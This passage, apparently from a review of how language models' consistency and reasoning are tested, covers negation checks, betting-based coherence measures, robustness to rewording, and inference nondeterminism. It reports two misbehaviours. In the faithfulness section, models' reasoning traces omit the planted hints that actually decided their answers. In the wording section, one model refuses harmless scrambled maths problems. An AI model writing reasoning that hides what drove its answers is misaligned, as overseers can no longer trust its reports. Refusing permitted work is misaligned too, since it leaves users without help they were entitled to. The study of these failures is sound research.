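The rates for single transformations seem to be the percentage of families in which the model's answers to the base question and the reformulation match, right or wrong. Gu and Chen describe them as the percentage in which both answers are right. By that definition, a model could not score higher on double negation, which applies to all 350 families, than on the base questions. But GPT-5.4 with high effort scores 95.4 percent on double negation and got only 92.9 percent of the base questions right.

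The definition of consistency could matter most for GPT-5.4's collapse on quantifiers, but a measure that ignored correctness would raise the score there from 20 percent to 30 percent at most. With high effort, the model answered 119 of the 250 quantifier questions wrongly, every time with "Cannot be determined". If it had given that answer to all five versions in a family, it would have been consistent in the relational sense. But it gave the answer to 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 of the double negations, 26 of the negation flips and 26 of the quantifier rewritings. That leaves five for the remaining version, so the model can have given the answer to every version in at most five of the 50 families.

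Some of the 119 answers may have been defensible. Consider the premise "All unicorns have horns" and the question "Do some unicorns have horns?" In Aristotle's logic, a statement about all unicorns implies that unicorns exist, so the answer is "Yes". Logicians call this assumption existential import. In modern predicate logic, the premise is true even if there are no unicorns, so the answer is "Cannot be determined". Gu and Chen note that the model often treated inferences with "all" and "some" as undetermined, which would happen if the answer key assumed existential import and the model did not. They print no question from the category and had not released the data with the paper, so existential import is only a possible explanation.

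Even if this explanation is right, the model is still inconsistent. A question and its double negation have the same answer in both logics, but the model called 14 more of the double negations undetermined.

### Tests without an answer key

CRTBench depends on an answer key, which many questions don't have. For example, nobody knows whether women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing models on such questions by using sets of inputs whose true answers must satisfy some relation. If the model's answers break the relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the test does not show which.

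Asking a model yes-or-no questions and their negations gives a minimum error rate. If the model gives the same answer to a question and its negation in 20 percent of pairs, each of those pairs contains exactly one error, so at least 10 percent of all the answers are wrong. The actual error rate could be much higher, because two answers can be consistent and both be wrong.

Fluri and colleagues first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change who is winning. Yet doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in 0.09 percent of 200,000 such positions. With the program on a stronger setting, these failures occurred in 0.05 percent of random positions, but in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of positions generated by an evolutionary search for inconsistencies.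 A highly skilled program can therefore still make rare but severe contradictions, and an examiner who draws test cases at random may miss most of them.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 0.2 in 10.9 percent of cases. GPT-4 also strongly violated Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), in 58.8 percent of cases. In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether defendants should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied bail but changed its decision in the defendant's favour when the researchers made the criminal record worse. These models are old, but later work has used the same method.

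### Betting against the model

Probabilities allow a more general test that covers negation, implication and all other such rules at once. The test treats each probability as a price. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6, then 60 cents should be a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "it will rain tomorrow" and 0.5 to "it will not rain tomorrow". For each statement, a bettor sells the model a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, priced at the model's own probability. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1, because exactly one of the statements is true, and so is certain to make 10 cents. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book.

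A bettor can exploit errors about implication in a similar way. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to "the team will win the tournament" but only 0.4 to "the team will survive the group stage", which it must do to win. The bettor sells the first ticket, buys the second, and has 10 cents left over. If the team wins the tournament, the two payments cancel out. If it survives the group stage but loses later, the bettor collects another dollar. If it goes out in the group stage, neither ticket pays. Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no single probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities.

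A language model has no money to lose, but the size of the guaranteed profit is a useful measure of incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define it as

profit = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to event i, Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the amount bet on event i, which is negative for a ticket sold. In the rain example the profit is 0.05, from selling half a ticket of each kind. This is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, since 0.55 and 0.45 add up to 1 and each differs by 0.05 from the model's probability. In a case from their data, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the combined range, which is 0.0334 more than the sum of the two.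 Bets of a third of a unit on each of the three events guarantee a profit of 0.0111.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a related betting measure to test forecasts against ten rules of probability. A check failed if the violation was at least as serious as giving a probability of 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 percent of the negation checks and 27 percent of the implication checks. Across models, less consistent forecasts were sometimes also less accurate. For the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), the correlation between violations and forecasting error was 0.92 on the platform questions. For the negation rule on questions from news articles, it was −0.36, meaning that models with fewer violations tended to forecast slightly worse.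 How well consistency works as a proxy for accuracy therefore depends a good deal on which rule is checked.

Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of fourteen events about the next day's return on a stock, with each event in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, a freely downloadable model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. None of the newer models was more coherent than GPT-OSS-120B on this task. Coherence and accuracy again went together, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but neither guarantees the other. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent but inaccurate.

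Random sampling does not explain much of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five runs. When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions into one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with questions about future political, economic and other events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, violation rates exceeded 50 percent for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them within one dialogue, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

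Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a persistent common representation that would keep their answers consistent across separate conversations. The evidence fits this conclusion, though thirty scenarios per model is a small sample. The conclusion also implies that a model can make its numbers agree when they appear together without having had a settled probability for each event beforehand. An auditor who tests consistency within one conversation therefore learns little about whether two users asking related questions will get compatible answers.

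### Where larger models score lower

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, examined the probabilities inside the models directly. They used models that had learned to predict text but had not had the later training that turns them into assistants, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. For a sentence such as "A golden retriever is a …", they converted the model's probability for a word into an estimate of the probability that the word is an acceptable continuation. They then computed how strongly these estimates support a rule, treating the words as independent. For the rule "if it is a dog, it is a mammal", the support is

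1 − p₁(1 − p₂)

where p₁ is the estimate for "dog" and p₂ the estimate for "mammal". If both were 0.5, the support would be 0.75, and a model passes if it does better than that. A transitivity test adds a premise: if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal.

Larger models often did worse. The smallest Gemma-3 model passed 79.7 percent of the implication tests and 81.0 percent of the transitivity tests, while the largest passed 45.2 and 40.4 percent. Llama and Qwen models also did worse overall as their size increased. Every model did badly on negation, passing between 16 and 23 percent of the tests.

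A small model can pass the implication test by giving every claim a low probability. With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.2, the support is 0.76 and the model passes, even though it rates the broader claim as less likely than the narrower one. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.6, the support is 0.64 and the model fails, although its predictions about dogs may be much more accurate. Richardson and colleagues found that larger models increasingly gave the specific word a higher probability than the broader one. In the Gemma-3 family, the average estimate for the broader word went from 0.17 above the narrower one to 0.24 below it as model size increased. "Dog" is probably just the more natural word after "A golden retriever is a", so the test may partly measure word choice rather than inference. Richardson and colleagues adjust for the number of plausible continuations, and their results hold under different versions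 of the adjustment, but they too warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. It is safer to conclude that greater size alone does not bring a model's predictions into line with these rules.

### Imposing consistency from outside

If a model contradicts itself under negation, a developer can add software that prevents it. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, describe such a wrapper for problems in which a set of premises makes a hypothesis H true, false or unknown. If H is true, not-H must be false, and the reverse; if H is unknown, so is not-H. The wrapper works as follows:

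1. It asks the model about H and, separately, about not-H. If one answer is "true" and the other "false", it accepts them.
2. If either answer is "unknown", it asks again and tells the model to keep "unknown" only if a specific premise is missing. If just one side then gets a definite answer, the wrapper works out the other from it.
3. If both sides are still unknown, it asks two yes-or-no questions: do the premises entail H, and do they entail not-H? It adopts a definite answer only if exactly one reply is "yes".
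4. If both sides have definite answers that conflict, it asks the model to choose between the two consistent options.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 204 problems from FOLIO, a benchmark with premises and hypotheses in formal logic. The wrapper raised accuracy from 63.7 to 68.1 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2 to 49.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using four to five model calls per problem. Both starting points are low partly because the instructions did not let the models write out any reasoning. Most of the gain came from problems the models had wrongly called unknown. The wrapper also made some answers worse. Claude had given a definite answer to 13 problems for which "unknown" was correct, and this rose to 21 with the wrapper.

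Every answer the wrapper returns belongs to a pair that obeys the negation rule, yet about a third of GPT-5.2's answers and half of Claude's were wrong. Huang and colleagues warn that a system can satisfy a local logical relation and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that even a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question passes the negation test and several others.

Imposed consistency also does not show that the model itself reasons from a shared set of logical rules. A programmer wrote the negation rule into the wrapper without changing the model's weights, and the wrapper would enforce the same rule on a model that guessed. If the model's contradictions came from a fault in one shared set of rules, one might expect a fix for negation to reduce other contradictions too, but the evidence for that is poor. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question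 together with its negation, strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but Bayes' rule violations did not improve. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove guaranteed betting profits under one rule and found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in consistency with other rules.

Imposing a consistency rule on a model's answers may not make the rule hold across separate questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three wordings of the same question. A wrapper that averages each answer with the next returns about 0.55 for the first wording and 0.65 for the second. The answers within each pair now agree, but a user who asks both questions still gets two different answers.

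## Stability across wording, subject matter, runs and versions

Tests of stability make changes that should not affect a system's reasoning, such as rewording a question, changing its subject matter, asking it again, or asking it of another version of the model. Turning a question into its contrapositive is different because it can make the question harder, so a wrong answer may come from the extra steps. Most stability tests measure only answers, and a system could keep giving right answers while reaching them in a different way, so these tests are better at exposing instability than at ruling it out.

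### Wording

Much of the research on rewording starts from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. The problems are on the internet, so models may have seen them in training. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, which turns problems from the set into templates with replaceable names and numbers. According to Kutakh's summary of their findings in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), models' accuracy on the two sets differed by up to 15 percent, and it fell by up to 65 percent when a problem contained an extra clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning logically.

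Some newer models handle such variants much better. Kutakh had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, reason step by step through 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. Its accuracy fell from 97.9 percent on the originals to 96.6 percent on the altered versions. It solved 18 problems only in the original form and 5 only in the altered form. The outcome therefore changed for 23 problems, which is a better measure of instability than the net loss of 13.

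Letting the model write Python programs did not help. With one program per problem, 31 problems went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, though the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The model almost always solved the original version of a problem about corn and cannoli. When the names and numbers changed, its programs failed on 9 of 11 variants, while its step-by-step reasoning failed on 2. Kutakh's explanation is that once the model has set a problem up wrongly, the computer carries out the wrong calculation. Many of the 1,000 pairs share an original, as in this example, so a few awkward problems can strongly affect the totals.

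Older and smaller models do far worse. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested three open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, with 7 or 8 billion weights each. They swapped the names in 341 GSM8K problems and changed the number format in another 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Neither change affects the right answer. They report how often a model solved the original but not the variant:

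| Model | All pairs | Names | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.8 percent on the same measure, even though Kutakh's variants also changed the quantities in the problem. The measure therefore does not explain the difference, which is probably due mostly to the models.

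But the highest rates are hard to believe. Mistral-7B flipped on 305 of the 677 pairs, so the percentages are shares of all pairs, including any whose original the model got wrong. To flip on 63.1 percent of the number-format pairs, it must have solved at least that share of the originals. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that a slightly later version of the same model solved only 39.7 percent of GSM8K problems. Han and colleagues may have chosen easier problems or used a better prompt, or their count may include changes from one wrong answer to another.

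How much accuracy falls when a problem is presented differently depends on both the type of change and the model. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order, writing the text along a zigzag path through a grid, or mixing the letters of two problems together. For all but one of the transformations, the prompt explained the change, and the model had to undo it before solving the problem. Average accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by up to 54 percent for the open-weight models, some of which scored zero on some transformations.

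Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to the usual way of presenting text. A narrower explanation, that these models are bad at unscrambling letters, fits the results at least as well. Gemini solved 99 percent of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65 percent when the same text ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference presumably comes from the decoding. All the models did relatively well with substituted words, the change closest to what a user might write.

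Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent on average, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. A refusal is a change in behaviour but not a false conclusion, so a specification of stability has to state whether it counts as a failure.

For more ordinary changes, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, took six multiple-choice benchmarks and added typos, stray quotation marks, personas and paraphrases. In checks by a language model and by human annotators, 99.8 percent of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer. The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks:

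| Model | Altered words (typos, spacing) | Characters added around the prompt | Added context (personas, emotional phrases) | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger and better models handled stray characters much better than other models did, but typos hardly any better. Llama-3.1-8B would seem perfectly stable if tested only on paraphrases, and very unstable if tested only on quotation marks and line breaks. These results are worst cases, so they look worse than an average over all the changes would. The effects were uneven enough that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models 63 percent of the time.

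Romanou and colleagues also separate hard questions from unstable answers. Suppose a model answers question i correctly in a share pᵢ of its wordings. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, the variance of the scores splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Two models can both be 80 percent accurate, with a variance of 0.16, and differ in stability. If a model gets 80 percent of questions right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording, all of its variance is between questions. If a model gets every question right in 80 percent of its wordings, all of its variance is between wordings of the same question, and only this model is unstable. Variance between wordings made up roughly half the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Because these figures are shares of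 the total variance, they can be large even for a model that rarely makes mistakes.

Typos also lower the accuracy of GPT-5.4, the model that did best on scrambled competition problems. When Zhu and colleagues mistyped one word in ten, its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and 14.7 points with it set to high. These results do not contradict those of Golikov and colleagues, because a typo can destroy information, while their transformations were all reversible and came with instructions for reversing them. If "48" becomes "84", a model cannot tell from the problem that the number is wrong, and it is marked wrong even if it calculates correctly with 84.

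Such cases seem to be common in the arithmetic tests. Among problems that four open-weight models had solved in their clean form, swapping adjacent characters led to a wrong answer 77 percent of the time when the swap affected a number and 33 percent when it did not. Part of the measured instability therefore comes from models reasoning correctly about a changed question. But GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy on benchmarks that have little to do with arithmetic, so altered numbers cannot explain all of the instability.

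### Subject matter

A system that applies one procedure to every subject should perform equally well on all of them. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tests this with a task that needs almost no knowledge. Its benchmark, WhatCounts, gives a model a list of items separated by vertical bars and asks, for example, "How many cities are above?" Every item should be counted, and none appears twice. Each list has between 7 and 650 items from one of six classes: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's full names, phone numbers or emojis. The results imply 80 questions per class.

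The semantic gap of a model m is the difference between its accuracy on its best class and on its worst:

gap(m) = max over classes e of Acc(m, e) − min over classes e of Acc(m, e)

The gap was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. Because the gap is measured between a model's best and worst classes, chance alone produces one. If a model had a 50 percent chance of success on every question, its best and worst classes would differ by about 14 points on average. The results for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are therefore weak evidence that class matters. Claude Sonnet 4's gap is larger than chance would usually produce, and o3's is much larger.

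Ríos-García and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models with higher average accuracy had larger gaps. This may be because the weaker models count so badly that they fail most questions in every class, which leaves little room for a gap.

The researchers then tried to rule out simpler explanations. One is that the model cannot tell where an item ends. Naming the separator in the prompt left o3's gap at 40 points, and putting tags around each item left it at 41. Another is that some items are longer. A chemical name in the benchmark averages 41 tokens and an emoji about 3, so a list of 100 chemicals is much longer than a list of 100 emojis. When the researchers gave every class the same number of tokens, all the gaps exceeded 25 points. This shows that a gap can occur without a difference in tokens, but it can't show that meaning is responsible, because the lists now differ in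 their number of items. A list of 1,000 tokens holds about 24 chemicals or 350 emojis, and 24 things are easier to count than 350.

The test most relevant to meaning scrambled the tokens inside each item. Accuracy changed substantially, especially for the stronger models, and Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that meaning affects counting. But when they also named the separator, the results differed little from those for intact lists. In their appendix, they infer that the models respond to the statistical distribution of the tokens rather than to their meaning. That seems the better reading, and it weakens the claim in the paper's title, though on either reading something that should be irrelevant to counting affects the count.

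They conclude more broadly that language models approximate algorithms instead of implementing them, and that the quality of the approximation depends on the input. The errors give this some support. For every model, more than half of the wrong answers were multiples of ten, while a counter that occasionally skipped an item would give a multiple of ten only about a tenth of the time. The models therefore seem to have been estimating. Accuracy was also poor for some classes on lists of only 7 to 17 items, so list length does not fully explain the errors.

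Even so, a model can have a procedure without using it. The prompt included no instruction to number the items, which would have turned counting into a series of easy steps. Ríos-García and colleagues gave some models a Python tool that could count for them, and accuracy rose, but the gap also grew. Those models also had to copy out the whole list when submitting their answer, so some of the remaining errors may have come from copying or from poor use of the tool. With o3, more reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy and tended to widen the gap.

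The four models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the evidence falls well short of supporting a conclusion about language models in general. The experiment does show that o3, with the settings tested, would fail a specification requiring roughly equal accuracy for every class of item, which is all a certifier needs to know. Accuracy figures do not settle whether o3 counts badly or does something other than counting, which is a version of Kripke's question about addition.

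### The same prompt twice

Recent research has challenged the common assumption that a repeated prompt will get the same answer at a temperature of zero, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). People expect the same answer because a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. The explanation for why answers can differ begins with how computers add numbers.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 0.4 to 100, gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. So (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Real machines keep more digits, but a language model performs a vast number of additions for every token.

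The order of those additions can depend on which other requests arrive at the same time, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. A service runs many requests together as a batch to use its processors efficiently. The programs that carry out the arithmetic, called kernels, split long sums into parts and then combine the results, and the best way to split a sum depends on the size of the batch. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, the choice of parts can also depend on the rest of the batch.

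The resulting differences are tiny, typically a few units in the last digit, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that they usually don't change which token is most probable. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and everything after it may diverge. A long reasoning trace has many more points where this can happen than a one-word answer.

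Parallel processors can make a model's answers vary between runs by finishing their work in an unpredictable order. This is a popular explanation for the variation, but according to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), the operations responsible are uncommon when running modern language models. Hydari and Iqbal cite a 2025 analysis by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which found that kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, often give identical results for identical batches. The whole batch then determines the answer, but a user controls only one request in it, so repeating that request can produce a different answer.

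Batch-invariant kernels remedy this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch. *DiFR* reports that such kernels produce identical results when the model, software and device are all fixed. An outsider with the same setup could then check a provider's output by running the model once and comparing the tokens exactly. Batch-invariant kernels are slower, because other kernels vary how they split sums to keep the processor busy, and a fixed order prevents this. The guarantee also holds only within a single setup. Many providers use several types of processor and their own software, and a different combination may add in a different order.

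Sampling relies on a random-number generator, so batch invariance alone does not make sampled output repeatable. Fixing the generator's starting point, or seed, repeats the draws, but the probabilities can still shift with the batch unless the arithmetic is also fixed.

Even a perfectly repeatable model repeats its mistakes and may change its answer when the user adds a comma. Variation between runs still matters, because it can make other tests misleading. Kutakh assumed that a temperature of zero made the results reproducible. If asking Claude Haiku 4.5 the *same* question twice changed the outcome in 2 percent of cases, then 23 changes in 1,000 altered problems would be almost no evidence about how names and numbers affect its answers. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, and acknowledge that their figure for instability under rewording may include variation between runs. An examiner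 can separate the effect of a change to the question from this variation by asking the original question several times and using how often the answers differ as a baseline.

### A new version

When a system's weights, standing instructions or decoder settings change, earlier test results describe only the old version. How well they predict the new version's behaviour depends on what changed, and overall accuracy can be a poor guide to this.

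In the WhatCounts experiments, Ríos-García and colleagues tested the effect of changed weights by comparing an older model, Tulu-2-13B, with six versions that other researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further. Each version was fine-tuned on 60,000 examples from one of three datasets unrelated to counting. Overall counting accuracy fell only slightly, from 22 percent to between 20 and 21 percent. But accuracy on addresses fell from 16 percent to between 9 and 12 percent, while accuracy on phone numbers rose from 20 percent to as much as 30 percent.

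Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that unrelated training shifts the pattern of failures unpredictably, but the evidence for any particular shift is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Two versions trained on the same dataset by different methods differed by 7 points on phone numbers, which the researchers do not consider substantial, so a rise of 10 points could be largely noise. The fall on addresses appeared in all six versions, but every comparison uses the same figure for the original model, which may have been high by chance. The results still illustrate how a familiar benchmark could miss such a change, since the six versions scored between 2.4 points below and 0.9 points above the original model on GSM8K.

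A small update can change relational properties, such as consistency within a family of questions, more than it changes accuracy. Suppose an update turns right answers into wrong ones on 17 of CRTBench's 1,750 questions. Accuracy falls by about one percentage point. If each of those questions belongs to a different family that was previously consistent, family consistency falls by 17 families out of 350, or nearly 5 points. A developer who wants to apply an old result to a new version should therefore rerun the same questions on both versions and count the changes in each direction, rather than compare the two totals.

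Changing a model's settings can have the same effect, even when its weights stay the same. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on clean text was 90.8 percent without reasoning and 90.5 percent with high reasoning effort, so the two settings looked equivalent. With mistyped words, however, accuracy fell more at high effort on three of the four benchmarks and less on the fourth. Each benchmark contributed only 100 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, Gu and Chen found that high effort helped the same model with nested negation and hurt it with quantifiers, which also suggests that results at one setting should not be carried over to another.

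The effect of temperature is easier to calculate. In the earlier example, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, and two draws differ 18 percent of the time. If its temperature is 1, halving the temperature squares the odds of "Yes" from 9:1 to 81:1, and two draws then differ about 2.4 percent of the time. Doubling the temperature instead reduces the odds to 3:1, and the draws differ 37.5 percent of the time. Greedy decoding gives "Yes" in all three cases. A developer can therefore make a system look much more or less consistent by changing the temperature, without changing what the model has learned.

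Changing the system prompt (a model's standing instructions) amounts to rewording every question at once. Romanou and colleagues' results with added personas and emotional phrases give some idea of the risk, which was small for Claude Opus 4.5 and large for Llama-3.1-8B.

Unrelated text earlier in the context can also make a model less accurate. Golikov and colleagues gave models several independent mathematics problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem when others came before it, while the commercial models were less affected. In the models examined more closely, the middle and late layers gave 10 to 16.5 percent of their attention to the earlier problems, but this does not prove that the attention caused the errors. A test that puts each question in a fresh conversation may therefore overstate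 how well a model does at the end of a long one.

Users may not know that a version has changed. Developers often give models dated names, such as o3-2025-04-16, which identify the weights as long as the developer never changes what they refer to. With batch-invariant kernels, an auditor who had a copy of the weights and the same setup could check this, because any difference in the tokens would mean that something in the system had changed. Without them, even an unchanged model will sometimes give different tokens, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences and could miss a small change to the weights.

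## Written reasoning as a record that can be checked

Comparing a system's answers does not show how it reached them. Many current models write out a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can use this trace as a record of how the system reasons only if it is faithful, meaning that its steps are what led to the answer. For the trace to justify the answer, its reasoning must be valid.

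### Valid traces and faithful traces

Suppose a model is given the premises "if it rains, the ground is wet" and "it rains", and is asked whether the ground is wet. In a second question, "the ground is wet" replaces "it rains", and the model is asked whether it is raining. The right answer to the second question is "Cannot be determined", because a sprinkler may have been running. The model answers "Yes" to both, and the prompt includes a remark that a professor thinks the answer is "Yes".

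| Trace | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: "It rains. If it rains, the ground is wet. So the ground is wet." | The model reaches "Yes" by these steps and ignores the professor. | The model takes "Yes" from the professor and writes a textbook derivation to go with it. |
| Invalid: "The ground is wet. If it rains, the ground is wet. So it is raining." | The model reads the conditional backwards, and this is how it reaches "Yes". | The model takes "Yes" from the professor and writes a bad argument for it. |

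A checker can tell whether a trace is valid by reading it. Whether the trace is faithful depends on what caused the answer, so checking that requires running the system again or examining the circuits inside the network.

A valid trace supports the answer regardless of how the trace was produced, but only a faithful trace is evidence about the system. For an auditor, the faithful but invalid trace may be the most informative of the four kinds, because it exposes a faulty rule that the model may apply to other questions.

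### Planting a hint

One test for faithfulness is to add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they showed models several solved multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the next question and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percent.

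Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and one might hope that their traces are more faithful. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their test works as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
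2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. When the hint was presented as information the model had obtained without authorization, Claude mentioned it 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent.

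Some answers would have switched without the hint, since answers vary between runs. Suppose 20 answers switch, 4 of them by chance, and 8 traces mention the hint. The raw rate of mentioning the hint is 8 in 20, or 40 percent, but the hint caused only 16 of the switches, so 8 in 16, or 50 percent, is a better estimate. The Anthropic researchers corrected their figures for chance.

The 25 percent rate applies only where a planted hint changed the answer, and most users plant no hints, so it does not show that three quarters of all the model's traces are unfaithful. A trace could also omit the professor and still list considerations that helped to produce the answer. A specification of faithfulness therefore has to state whether a trace must mention every influence on the answer or only avoid made-up steps that played no part in it. The first requirement is probably impossible for either people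 or models to meet in full.

### Editing the trace

The second main test is to alter a step in the trace and check whether the answer changes, as it should if the step leads to the answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did roughly this with nine open-weight reasoning models of up to 32 billion weights.

They started with 600 competition problems in mathematics that every model had solved. They cut each trace at five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, made an edit there, and let the same model carry on. There were seven kinds of edit:

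- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- a false mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic

For each edited trace, they drew eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five of them reached the right answer.

One problem is to find a two-digit number N such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times N. So 500 + N = 9N − 12, and N is 64. The researchers inserted into one model's trace the claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to the equation.

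Most models recovered from nearly every edit. The smallest model did worst, and early edits did more harm than late ones. Results were similar on 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent even after five wrong steps separated by their own reasoning.

The traces may still have shaped the answers, even though the answers did not follow the edits. In the example with N, the model rejected the false claim in writing, and its answer followed from the corrected trace. It also still had the problem in its context and could start again. A model with a perfectly faithful trace might recover just as well as one that ignored its trace, so the experiment measures recovery rather than faithfulness. A more direct test would require an answer immediately after the edit, with no room for further steps.

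Other results from the same study show that the written text does influence what comes next. After a paraphrase, 7 or 8 percent of the sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15 percent in ordinary traces. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. It shortened the traces of seven models by 22 to 62 percent but more than tripled the length for the other two. In the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated opening near the start of a trace raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points.

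Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrased traces with the originals by hand to confirm that the content was the same. The paraphrases still made a difference, so the logical content of the steps was not all that mattered. The models seem to have picked up the confident style of the paraphrases and checked their work less. An auditor who read the traces only for their argument would miss this influence.

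### When a model has to write things down

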